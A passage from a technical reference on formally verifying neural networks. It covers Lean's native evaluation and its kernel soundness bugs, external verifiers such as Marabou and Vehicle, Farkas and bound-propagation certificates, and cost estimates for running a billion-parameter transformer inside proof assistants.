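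On 3 February, Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each computation would instead get its own axiom. In his example, the axiom list for the theorem `bv_axiomCheck` had included `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The new list replaces both with `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. This name identifies the theorem and the tactic, and clicking on it in an editor leads to where the tactic ran.

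The change arrived in Lean 4.29.0 on 27 March 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026). Lean's developers deprecated the old mechanism at that point and removed it in version 4.35.0.

For a neural network, the number of axioms depends on how the user states the result. A program that runs the network on all 10,000 test images and checks the number of correct answers needs one axiom, while proving a separate lemma for each image would need 10,000.

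The new design also fixes a problem with programs that give different answers on different runs. Mario Carneiro demonstrated this problem in *soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023).

His program read a random byte and returned "true" or "false" depending on its value. The kernel ran it twice and could accept one proof that the result was "false" and another that it was "true". Together these proved a contradiction, and `#print axioms` reported no axioms. This worked about one time in four. Since the kernel no longer runs compiled code, it cannot get two different results in this way.

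### What a native Lean proof relies on

In addition to the kernel, a user of `native_decide` has to trust:

- Lean's compiler, which translates definitions into an intermediate language and then into C
- the C compiler and linker
- Lean's runtime, which manages memory and contains low-level C code
- every annotation that replaces the code of a function the program uses

Three annotations make Lean's compiler replace a function with other code. `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, `extern` substitutes a function from another language, such as C, and `csimp` substitutes a Lean function proved equal to the original. Only `csimp` requires a proof, and that proof may depend on unproved assumptions. A forward pass cannot avoid such replacements, because Lean's fast arrays and floating-point operations depend on them.

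In *Type theory of lean 4*, a discussion that Cheval started in 2022, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura wrote that he deeply regretted adding `reduceBool`, which he had never intended for formalised mathematics. He considered it a far bigger risk than the kernel's use of GMP, a large-integer library. GMP has a clear specification, heavy testing and several possible replacements, whereas Lean has only one compiler, which does a much more complex job. Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`.

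### Carneiro's objection

*ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) objects that users of native evaluation were trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler" as well as the compiler itself, because any library or user can add replacement annotations. The general axiom did not show which annotations a proof had used, so Carneiro thought the axiom list was useful only for confirming that a proof did not use native evaluation.

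He supported this with an example file in which a temporary annotation replaces a function's code, which leads to a contradiction. The file then redefines a respected tactic to secretly use this contradiction. Once the annotation has expired, the axiom list and the printed definitions look normal.

Böving replied that the risk is smaller for `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers. It runs a fixed program that uses only annotations from Lean's core library, which people can review. Carneiro answered that a reader could not tell afterwards whether `bv_decide` or something else had produced the axiom. The named axioms of 2026 largely solve this problem for honest projects. They also give a careful reader the exact equation to examine, but do not list the annotations behind it.

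Other replies propose ways to reduce the trust required. In *Trusting native_decide*, a discussion that Voss started in 2025, Jason Rute suggests a restricted version of `native_decide` without known exploits, so that only a real compiler bug could make it unsound. Carneiro thinks Lean could ban `implemented_by` and `extern` or allow only an approved list, and could track the axioms behind each `csimp` proof. Lean would have to make these checks during compilation, because the compiled file does not record how the compiler produced the code. An approved list would suit neural networks, since a forward pass needs only arithmetic, comparisons and arrays.

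Another proposal is to prove the result again without native evaluation. GasStationManager built an AI agent that replaces calls to `native_decide` with ordinary proofs. In its first tests, the agent eventually succeeded on all the proofs, which AI systems had written for competition problems. These proofs used native evaluation for fairly small calculations. Böving pointed out that native evaluation is mainly useful for large ones, where even a record of the computation's steps would be too much for the kernel to process.

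Running the same compiled program again can reveal a hardware fault or a result that varies, but a wrong annotation or a consistent compiler bug will give the same wrong answer every time. For a test set of 10,000 images, a user could run all of them natively and repeat a random sample with kernel reduction. Agreement on the sample would be good evidence that the compiled arithmetic is correct, though it would not prove the result for the other images.

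An independent evaluator would be more convincing. Böving says that Lean's developers do not want to verify the existing compiler, because they would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed it. He considers separate, trustworthy evaluation engines more realistic. De Moura had suggested a much simpler compiler for proofs by reflection, small enough to verify. Carneiro would like a tactic that handles only pure computation and produces proofs for the kernel to check.

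### Proofs of False through native evaluation

Any disagreement between compiled code and a function's definition can produce a contradiction. The kernel proves one answer from the definition, native evaluation supplies the other as an axiom, and every statement then follows. Rute (2025), *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, discusses the three main causes of the known examples.

The simplest cause is a wrong replacement annotation. Anyone can write one deliberately. Rute considers mistaken annotations in libraries the most likely problem in practice, although developers fix them as soon as they find them.

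Input and output functions cause a subtler problem. Lean's definitions treated the outside world as having only one possible state, so two readings of a counter had to be equal, but in the compiled program the counter changes between readings.

The remaining cause is a bug in the compiler or runtime. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean's function for extracting part of a string. If the requested position was extremely large, the function's definition returned an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review, and Lean's developers fully fixed it within five days. The false proof's axiom list included a named native axiom, so a reader who checked the list would have had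 a warning.

A forward pass uses no input, output or string operations, so none of these published examples would affect it directly. An error in the code for arithmetic or arrays would be more serious, but ordinary programs use that code constantly and would probably expose it.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

The alternative to native evaluation is to trust the kernel, but Lean's kernel also had several serious bugs in 2026. The Lean Language Reference lists 12 kernel changes in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August. Five fix soundness bugs, a sixth fixes a possible one, and the rest mostly add checks. The five include the bugs that Hulin and Kumar found in July. Two of the five, including Kumar's, could also cause comparator, Lean's tool for checking suspicious proofs, to accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an external checker.

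Kumar's bug has the issue number 14576. It concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. The kernel did not properly type-check arguments for parameters that a definition never uses. De Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives the sequence of events:

- On 25 July, Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI, and it contained no visible gaps.
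- On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug.
- One hour after the report, Lean's developers had a fix.

Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof. It also quotes de Moura as saying that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs.

More bugs did follow. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models:

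- The kernel stored the results of equality tests and combined them. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal, even where its own test would not have accepted this. The answer could therefore depend on the order of earlier tests.
- A check for whether a term is a proposition sometimes answered "no" when it should have rejected the term as malformed.
- Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory, and this 32-bit count could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's data.

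All three required specially constructed input, so, like the July bugs, they are unlikely to affect a calculation written in good faith. Bugs in arithmetic, however, could affect such a calculation. Carneiro said in 2025 that the growing list of built-in operations on natural numbers had already introduced two soundness bugs. Lean 4.34.0 also requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because earlier GMP versions have bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases. The GMP bugs weaken de Moura's favourable comparison of GMP with the compiler, but GMP is still much easier to replace.

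The same release limits natural numbers in the kernel to 128 MB by default. An exact transformer whose numbers triple in length at each layer, as estimated earlier, would exceed this limit by the 17th layer.

### What independent checkers can replay

Other programs can check a kernel proof, which is an advantage even if the official kernel has bugs. Besides its official kernel, Lean has nanoda, a separate implementation in Rust; lean4lean, a partially verified checker in Lean; and con-leche and con-ron, verified kernels in Lean and Rust respectively.

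Comparator can run several of these kernels on one proof. It builds the untrusted files in a sandbox, exports the proof, and gives it to the kernels outside the sandbox. It also checks that the theorem's statement matches a trusted copy and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

When Lean proves a float32 output by reduction, nanoda can repeat every step because Lean's float model consists of ordinary definitions. Checking whole libraries this way is practical, since kiota, another independent Rust checker, takes 36.8 minutes to check Mathlib, according to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*. But each checker must repeat the reductions, so a calculation that takes one kernel an hour may take several hours to check with all five.

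External checkers cannot repeat a native computation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. With the new axioms, they can still check the rest of the proof if the user permits the axiom for that computation. This would confirm that a claim about a network follows from its computed outputs, but not that the outputs are correct. Extending lean4lean to native proofs would require a formal account of Lean's intermediate language and much of its compiler. Carneiro adds that Lean derives the kernel and compiled versions of a program separately from a common source it does not store, so some of the necessary information is missing.

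Independent kernels can also share a bug. Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the stored equality tests, but it accepted the false proof based on the check for propositions. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have that bug. The memory overflow affected only kernels that use Lean's runtime, so it did not affect nanoda. Checking a proof with several kernels therefore protects best when the kernels differ in language and design.

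## Using results from external neural network verifiers

Proving a claim about every input in a region can require very long calculations. Specialised verifiers such as Marabou do this work outside the proof assistant by searching the region for an input that violates the desired property. If Marabou finds one, a kernel can confirm this by running the network once on that input. If Marabou reports that none exists, there is no such simple check. A user can either accept the result as a postulate or have the verifier produce a certificate and check that.

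### Vehicle: from a specification to an Agda module

Vehicle is a language for stating properties of neural networks, with a compiler that translates these properties for other tools. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used the language to connect Marabou to Agda, another proof assistant based on type theory.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, with a crosswind that pushes it sideways. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network c receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. The property required of the network is that, whenever x and y lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

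$$|c(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

The proof goes through these steps:

1. The user writes the property in Vehicle's language, which describes the network only as a function from two numbers to one.
2. Vehicle reads the network from an ONNX file and checks that its inputs and outputs have the declared sizes.
3. Vehicle negates the property, because Marabou searches for counterexamples. The expression inside the absolute value can be too large or too small, so this gives two queries.
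4. Marabou finds no solution to either query. This takes about 20 seconds on a laptop.
5. Vehicle saves the verdict in a proof file, together with a hash of the network file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the file does.
6. Vehicle generates an Agda module. It declares the network as a postulate and states the property as a theorem called `safe`, with a call to Vehicle in place of a proof.

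When Agda checks the module, Vehicle compares the network file with the stored hash. If someone has retrained the network, the hashes differ and the check fails. Otherwise Vehicle returns the saved verdict without running Marabou again.

The rest of the proof is ordinary mathematics in Agda. Write the network's output as y − 2x + d, where the property guarantees |d| < 1.25. Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the car's velocity and the wind speed, and the next position is

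$$p = d + g - 2e_1 + e_0$$

where g is the latest change in the wind and e₁ and e₀ are the errors in the current and previous readings. The distance from the middle is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The next sensor reading is less than 3.25, so the property applies again at the next step. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

The network has more than 20,000 nodes, while those in the earlier Coq formalisations that Daggitt and colleagues cite had 10 or 20. Agda never loads the weights, so the size of the network affects only Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues admit that a network this large is "complete overkill" for the task. *Vehicle* (2024), a later paper on the same tool, calls the car example a toy scenario, but also says the proof is believed to be the first modular proof of its kind to combine automatic and interactive provers.

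### Vehicle in other provers

By 2026 Vehicle could also export properties to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the industrial prover Imandra, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues describe in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). Supporting each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of new compiler code, compared with about 60,000 for Vehicle's links to training and verification tools.

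Rocq and Imandra receive the network as an opaque function and its property as an axiom. Isabelle receives a locale, a named set of assumptions under which the user can prove theorems. Only the Agda and Rocq versions check the hash, so Isabelle and Imandra users have to make sure themselves that the verifier's result still applies to the current network.

The largest example in the 2026 paper is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network calculates each dose from five measurements, including the patient's temperature and current drug concentration. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the system stays safe indefinitely. The proof uses derivatives and exponentials, which Agda's standard library does not support.

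Daggitt and colleagues argue that putting realistic networks inside a proof assistant is impractical, because the networks may have millions of parameters and PyTorch has about 3,500 operators. Leaving the network outside enlarges the trusted base, which then includes Marabou, the Vehicle compiler and the code that reads the network file. They consider a mistranslation unlikely because Vehicle's language is small.

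### Attala's robot controllers

Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, combines Marabou with Isabelle. RoboChart is a graphical language for designing robot software. Attala starts with a design that has a conventional controller, replaces the controller with a network, and aims to prove that the new system's outputs differ from the old system's by at most a constant ε. The original design serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate property for the network.

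The method applies to controllers that repeat the same cycle and keep no memory between cycles. In the case study, a network replaces a standard feedback controller in a Segway robot. Isabelle verifies the behaviour of the software as a whole, and Marabou verifies the network.

If the old controller is a linear formula k(x), the claim about one output becomes two Marabou queries. Marabou searches for an input where the network's output exceeds k(x) + ε in the first query, and for one where it is below k(x) − ε in the second. Isabelle does not check a certificate in the thesis's workflow, so the final result also depends on Marabou's answers being correct. Attala translated the network components into Isabelle's framework by hand and left automating this to later work.

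### What a wrong verdict would prove

If Marabou wrongly approved the car's controller, Agda would accept a proof that the car never leaves the road, even if the real car does. Agda's logic would remain consistent, because it contains no other facts about the controller and some functions, such as y − 2x, do have the property Marabou checked.

A wrong verdict does more damage if the prover also has the network's definition. For example, a verifier might wrongly report that the output of the two-input network from the start of this reference is above −3/2 everywhere in the unit square. The kernel can compute that the output at (¼, 0) is −7/4. Together with the postulated verdict, this proves that −7/4 is greater than −3/2, a contradiction from which every other statement follows. Two incompatible verdicts about the same opaque network would have the same effect. In Isabelle, the contradiction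 would stay inside the locale and not affect theorems proved elsewhere.

Such errors are possible, since rounding has led verifiers to approve false claims of robustness. A mistake in translating the question would be just as harmful. The 2022 paper's listings of the intermediate steps give the range of the readings as 3.25 ≤ x ≤ −3.25. This is probably a misprint, but if a compiler did produce that range, every network would pass, because no number lies in it.

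The 2022 version of Vehicle also could not detect changes to the generated Agda module. If a user changed 1.25 to 0.1 there, the network's hash would stay the same and Vehicle would still confirm the theorem.

### A Farkas certificate by hand

A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier's search. For linear constraints, the standard kind comes from Farkas' lemma. It says that a system of inequalities Av ≤ b has no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers λ with

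$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} A = 0, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} b < 0$$

The verifier finds the multipliers, and the checker needs only the easy direction of the lemma. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives 0 ≤ λᵀb, which is false, so no v can satisfy all the inequalities.

The earlier claim was that the two-input network's output stays above −2 in the unit square. A counterexample would satisfy −2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1 ≤ −2. ReLU is not linear, so the proof splits into two cases, depending on whether the first neuron is active.

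If the first neuron is inactive, h₁ is 0 and the counterexample satisfies 2h₂ ≤ −1. Adding twice the inequality −h₂ ≤ 0 gives 0 ≤ −1, so this case is impossible.

If the first neuron is active, h₁ equals ½x₁ − x₂ + ¼. The counterexample then has to satisfy these inequalities, among others:

| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −x₁ + 2x₂ + 2h₂ ≤ −½ | The output is at most −2 | 1 |
| x₁ + ½x₂ − h₂ ≤ ¼ | ReLU is never below its argument | 1 |
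| −h₂ ≤ 0 | ReLU is never negative | 1 |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | The input lies in the square | 5/2 |

The coefficients of x₁, x₂ and h₂ each add up to zero, and the right-hand sides add up to −¼. The sum is 0 ≤ −¼, so this case is impossible too. The whole proof consists of one split and six multipliers.

To check a certificate, a program multiplies each nonzero coefficient by its multiplier and adds the results. The time this takes is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and also grows with the length of the fractions. In a dense network, each weight appears once in the linear constraints, so checking one case takes about as many multiply-accumulates as one forward pass.

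Checking the certificate involves much shorter numbers than an exact forward pass through a deep network. The certificate supplies every multiplier directly, so no product passes from one layer to the next. If the multipliers have 53-bit significands and the weights have 24-bit ones, each product needs at most 77 bits at any depth. Sums need more bits if the numbers differ greatly in size.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) develops certificates of this kind with exact rational numbers. One theorem shows that a system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The active case above has three variables and uses exactly four. Gokavarapu also clears denominators and divides by common factors to keep each inequality short. The paper provides theorems, checking algorithms and small worked examples, but no evidence about speed on trained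 networks.

### Marabou's proof trees

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to Marabou. Each proof is a tree with the same structure as the search, branching whenever Marabou splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Each leaf normally contains a vector that proves its case impossible.

Marabou writes a case as equations Av = 0 together with lower and upper bounds l and u on the variables. A leaf's vector w combines the equations into one, with coefficients α = wᵀA. The left-hand side of this equation should be 0, but the largest value it can take within the bounds is

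$$\sum_{\alpha_i > 0} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{\alpha_i < 0} \alpha_i l_i$$

If this number is negative, the case has no solution. Unlike the multipliers in the previous example, the entries of w can be negative, and the coefficients do not have to cancel exactly. A small rounding error in w changes the sum only slightly, so an exact checker can use vectors from a floating-point solver as long as the sum is clearly below zero.

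Marabou also tightens bounds during its search, often thousands of times. It keeps two vectors for each variable, used to derive the variable's current lower and upper bounds from the original ones, instead of saving every step. Some tightenings depend on ReLU's nonlinearity. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 1, so is its output. Marabou records these tightenings as separate lemmas, which may use only rules from the checker's fixed list.

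Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Of 180 queries, Marabou reported that 113 had no counterexample:

- The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each on average.
- Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average.
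- Checking was faster than solving, by 66.5% on average.
- The checker rejected 77 leaves, which belonged to 16 of the queries.

The rejected leaves probably resulted from rounding errors in Marabou. The solver cvc5 showed that all 77 cases were impossible, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's verdicts were correct even though its proofs for these cases were wrong.

If each leaf stores one 64-bit number for every equation, an average proof is roughly 30 MB, excluding its lemmas. Checking it takes up to about 170 million multiply-accumulates, or 50 seconds at the rate Coq's `vm_compute` reached with hardware floats. Exact fractions would take longer. This is feasible, but the networks are about an eighth the size of the image classifier this reference uses as an example.

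The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before proof production begins. Isac and colleagues also had to turn off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production was still compatible with only some of the verifier's features.

### The checker in Imandra

The original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could make it accept a wrong proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a replacement written in Imandra, which has exact arithmetic. Imandra can run programs and prove theorems about them in the same language, so the verified checker can run without being translated.

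Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, describe a later version. It goes through the tree as follows:

1. At each branch, it checks that the two children are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU in the query.
2. It checks every lemma and updates the bounds.
3. At each leaf, it builds the linear combination from the vector and checks that the result is negative.
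4. It accepts the proof only if every part passes.

The Imandra proofs establish that the checker applies Farkas' lemma correctly, both at the leaves and for the bounds that lemmas depend on. They also establish several properties of the splits and lemmas, but not yet that the entire program accepts only correct proofs. The checker is therefore partly verified under the definition used here.

In their comparison with the C++ version, exact arithmetic made checking more reliable but less scalable. They expect better data structures to reduce the difference in scalability.

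The checker takes the equations and bounds as given. To turn an accepted proof into a theorem about a network defined in Isabelle, Coq or Lean, a user would also have to prove that the equations describe that network. This requires comparing every weight once, which takes little computation compared with checking thousands of leaves. The comparison would catch a transposed matrix or any change that preprocessing made to the equations.

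### Why case splits limit complete proofs

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Checking one leaf of the proof tree takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so the number of leaves determines whether checking the whole proof is practical. If a proof has to split k ReLUs in every branch, it has 2ᵏ leaves. An average ACAS Xu proof is about as large as a full split on 14 of the network's 300 ReLUs. A full split on 28 would give about 270 million leaves, and one on all 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

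Good verifiers tighten bounds first to avoid most splits, but some networks and properties may still require enormous trees. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

A better certificate format is unlikely to solve this in general. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. If every query without a counterexample had a proof of polynomial size that a checker could verify in polynomial time, then NP would equal coNP. As Isac and colleagues point out, whether they are equal is a major open problem, and most complexity theorists expect they are not.

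Verifiers can still reuse parts of a proof. Suppose the multipliers at one leaf use only two of the split assumptions, that neurons 3 and 7 are active. The leaf's certificate then shows that no counterexample has both neurons active, so the verifier can skip every other branch that assumes both are. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives rules for sharing such results between branches and joining all the certificates into one tree, and outlines a protocol for testing how much this helps.

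### Certificates for bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids splits by replacing each ReLU with linear bounds. If a neuron's argument a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(a - l)$$

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of ReLU's graph.

In the two-input network, the argument a₁ of the first ReLU lies in [−¾, ¾], so h₁ is at most ½a₁ + 3/8. The output contains −2h₁, so this upper bound on h₁ gives a lower bound on the output. The output also contains 2h₂, for which the verifier uses the lower bound αa₂. Substituting both gives

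$$\text{output} \;\ge\; \left(2\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x_1 + (1 + \alpha)x_2 - 2 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$$

The lowest value of the right-hand side in the unit square depends on α:

| Slope α | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5/2 |
| ¼ | −17/8 |
| 1 | −5/2 |

The slopes 0 and 1 give no better bounds than plain intervals. An external optimiser can find a better slope, ¼, and a checker then only has to repeat the substitution. The slope is therefore a certificate, which for this network is a single number.

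Even with the best slope, the linear bounds do not prove that the output stays above −2. At the input (¼, 0), they allow h₁ to be 9/16, although its real value is 3/8. With h₂ = 0, the output would be −17/8. No choice of multipliers can rule out this value without more information about the first ReLU. The bound is not evidence that the property is false either, so a verifier that relies on it must return "unknown". The certificate in the previous example proves the claim with one split on the first ReLU.

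A certificate without splits has a predictable size. If it stores a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs for every neuron, the certificate for the image classifier contains about 217,000 numbers, roughly twice the network's number of weights. A checker can save space by starting from one property of the outputs and substituting backwards through the layers. Once it has bounds on every ReLU's argument, this takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass. Getting tight bounds for a deep network takes more work, since the checker may have to substitute backwards from every hidden neuron, but the work does not double with each additional ReLU.

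*TorchLean* accepts certificates in this style from α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines optimised slopes with splits. A certificate contains:

- an interval for the argument of each ReLU
- linear bounds for each node of the network's graph
- the slopes
- optionally, a list of ReLUs that the verifier assumes to be active or inactive

The checker repeats each step on TorchLean's own graph and rejects the certificate if the results do not match. It also checks that the assumed ReLU states are consistent with the intervals.

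For the 640-weight digit classifier, checking took at most 0.057 milliseconds per image, but that network has no hidden layer, so ReLUs do not loosen its bounds. The largest networks in the paper's verification benchmark are the MNIST classifiers described earlier. Lean checked those in native floating point, so the benchmark times do not measure how long the kernel would take.

The list of assumed ReLU states lets a user combine bound propagation with splits. Each certificate then covers one branch, and a separate argument has to show that the branches cover every case. For the two-input network, a single split gives the exact minimum of −7/4. Each further split can tighten the bounds but adds another certificate to check.

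## Estimating the cost for billion-parameter transformers

The largest example network in Brucker and Stell's Isabelle package has 131 parameters, while current language models have billions. A first estimate of the time needed to run such a model in a prover is

$$T = N \cdot c \cdot P$$

where N is the number of multiply-accumulates in one forward pass, c the time for one of them in seconds, and P the number of passes. The model's configuration determines N almost exactly. The uncertainty is mostly in c, which varies enormously between evaluators. Seven billion operations take 81 days at a millisecond each, two hours at a microsecond and 7 seconds at a nanosecond.

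### Counting a transformer's operations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately.

Nearly all the parameters are entries of weight matrices, and each entry multiplies one activation per token. A forward pass therefore takes about one multiply-accumulate per parameter per token. (Papers that count floating-point operations give twice this number, because they count the multiplication and the addition separately.)

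Take Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in April 2025 with its weights and configuration. It has 36 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers.

| Part | Matrix sizes | Multiply-accumulates per token (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Keys and values | 2 × (4,096 × 1,024) | 8.4 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Feed-forward part | 3 × (4,096 × 12,288) | 151.0 |
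| One layer | | 192.9 |
| All 36 layers | | 6,945.8 |
| Scores for the next token | 4,096 × 151,936 | 622.3 |
| Total | | 7,568.1 |

The model has 8.19 billion parameters, but 622 million of them are a table with one row per vocabulary token, and looking up a row needs no multiplication.

Attention adds operations that involve no weights. The model has 32 attention heads, each working with vectors of 128 numbers. To compare the current token with one visible token, a head computes a dot product of length 128. It then adds a multiple of another 128-number vector to its result. This makes 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 multiply-accumulates per layer, or 294,912 over all the layers. A token at position t sees t tokens, including itself, so a prompt of n tokens takes

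$$N(n) \approx 6.95 \times 10^9\, n \;+\; 294{,}912 \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \;+\; 6.2 \times 10^8$$

if the theorem concerns only the token that follows the prompt.

For 1,000 tokens, this gives about 7.1 × 10¹², of which attention contributes 2%. For 32,768 tokens, it gives 3.9 × 10¹⁴, of which attention contributes 41%. At position 23,552, a token's attention takes exactly as much computation as all the weight matrices in the layers. Extending a text takes less computation than reprocessing it from the start, because the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same and can be reused. Generating 100 more tokens after a 1,000-token prompt adds about 11%.

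Some models use only part of their weights for each token. The largest model in the same family, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token. Computation time depends on the parameters used per token, while storage depends on the total.

### What one operation costs

*Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2025) timed Isabelle's simplifier on programs other than neural networks. It also tested HOL4 and HOL Light, two related provers that compute by rewriting, and Candle, a version of HOL Light whose kernel has a machine-checked soundness proof.

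Candle's kernel has a built-in computation function that converts a term into a simpler internal form, interprets that form using ordinary large-integer arithmetic, and converts the result back. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that every equation it returns also follows from the logic's basic rules. They then copied the function into HOL4's kernel with minor changes. The HOL4 timings below are for the older rewriting method.

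One test reverses a list 1,000 times, and another simulates Conway's Game of Life on a 100 × 100 grid. Dividing the total times by the number of list elements moved, or by the number of grid cells and steps, gives these approximate costs:

| Unit of work | Candle | HOL4 | Isabelle | HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One element, list of 256 | 0.08 µs | 4 µs | 40 µs | 260 µs |
| One element, list of 2,048 | 0.05 µs | 5 µs | 390 µs | 2,100 µs |
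| One grid cell, one step | 0.8 µs | 57 µs | 150 µs | 1,500 µs |

In Isabelle and HOL Light, the time needed to move one element grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, probably because rewriting has to rebuild the surrounding term after each step. If the trend continues, Isabelle would take about 0.8 milliseconds to move one element of a 4,096-entry row, not counting any arithmetic.

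Arithmetic is also slow, because these provers represent numbers in binary with one symbol per digit. Isabelle took 14 seconds to compute the factorial of 256, or about 55 milliseconds per multiplication. Each step multiplied a number averaging about 750 bits by one of up to 9 bits. Schoolbook multiplication of two 24-bit numbers needs about a ninth as much work, which suggests about 6 milliseconds. The same reasoning gives about 1 millisecond for HOL4 and 0.3 for HOL Light. A reasonable estimate for one multiply-accumulate by rewriting is therefore 0.1 to 10 milliseconds.

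The Coq timings are for work closer to that of a neural network. In the Cholesky benchmark by Bertholon and colleagues, a step with hardware floats in bytecode took 0.31 microseconds for a matrix of size 200 and 0.30 for one of size 400, although the larger matrix needs eight times as many steps. Additions and multiplications account for only about 8% of the time at size 400, so a program that uses arrays instead of lists might be several times faster. In machine code, a step took about 0.1 microseconds. A step with floats emulated using integers took 6.6 microseconds in bytecode and 1.3 in machine code.

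Floating-point values also create work for the garbage collector. *OCamlJIT 2.0* (2010), which describes a faster way to run OCaml bytecode, attributes much of the running time of numerical programs to allocating a separate block of memory for every float. Coq's bytecode machine allocates floats in the same way. Each multiply-accumulate creates two 16-byte blocks, so processing one token would allocate about 240 GB, nearly all of which would be discarded immediately. Compilation can help. On one floating-point benchmark in the same paper, OCaml bytecode took 14.78 seconds and optimised machine code took 0.80 seconds.

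There is no comparable timing for Lean's kernel. Coq's ordinary reduction took about a microsecond for a trivial recursive call, and a float32 multiply-accumulate in Lean probably takes dozens of steps. A time of 10 microseconds to 1 millisecond per multiply-accumulate therefore seems plausible, but this is a guess.

Compiled Lean code is much faster. Checking one robustness certificate for the 640-weight digit classifier in *TorchLean* took 0.032 milliseconds, or 50 nanoseconds per weight. A good compiled loop over packed arrays should need about one nanosecond per weight on one processor core.

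### Time estimates for Qwen3-8B

The table multiplies these figures by 7.57 × 10⁹ for a single token and by 7.09 × 10¹² for a 1,000-token prompt. All entries are estimates for one processor core and exclude the time needed to load the weights.

| Method | Time per multiply-accumulate | One token | 1,000-token prompt | Evidence for the time per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in Isabelle, HOL4 or HOL Light | 0.1–10 ms | 9 days–2.4 years | 22–2,200 years | Timings of other programs |
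| Lean kernel, float32 model | 10 µs–1 ms | 21 hours–88 days | 2–220 years | No direct timing |
| Coq, emulated floats | 1–10 µs | 2–21 hours | 82 days–2.2 years | Matrix benchmark |
| Candle's compute function, whole-number codes | 0.2–2 µs | 25 minutes–4 hours | 16–160 days | Timings of other programs |
| Coq bytecode, hardware floats | 0.1–1 µs | 13 minutes–2 hours | 8–82 days | Matrix benchmark |
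| Coq machine code, hardware floats | 0.03–0.3 µs | 4–38 minutes | 2.5–25 days | Matrix benchmark |
| Compiled Lean, machine floats | 1–50 ns | 8 seconds–6 minutes | 2 hours–4 days | Digit classifier, assumed lower limit |

Considering only the arithmetic, Coq's faster evaluators can therefore feasibly process a single token. But few interesting statements about a language model concern a one-token prompt. A realistic prompt would take Coq days or weeks, and rewriting is infeasible.

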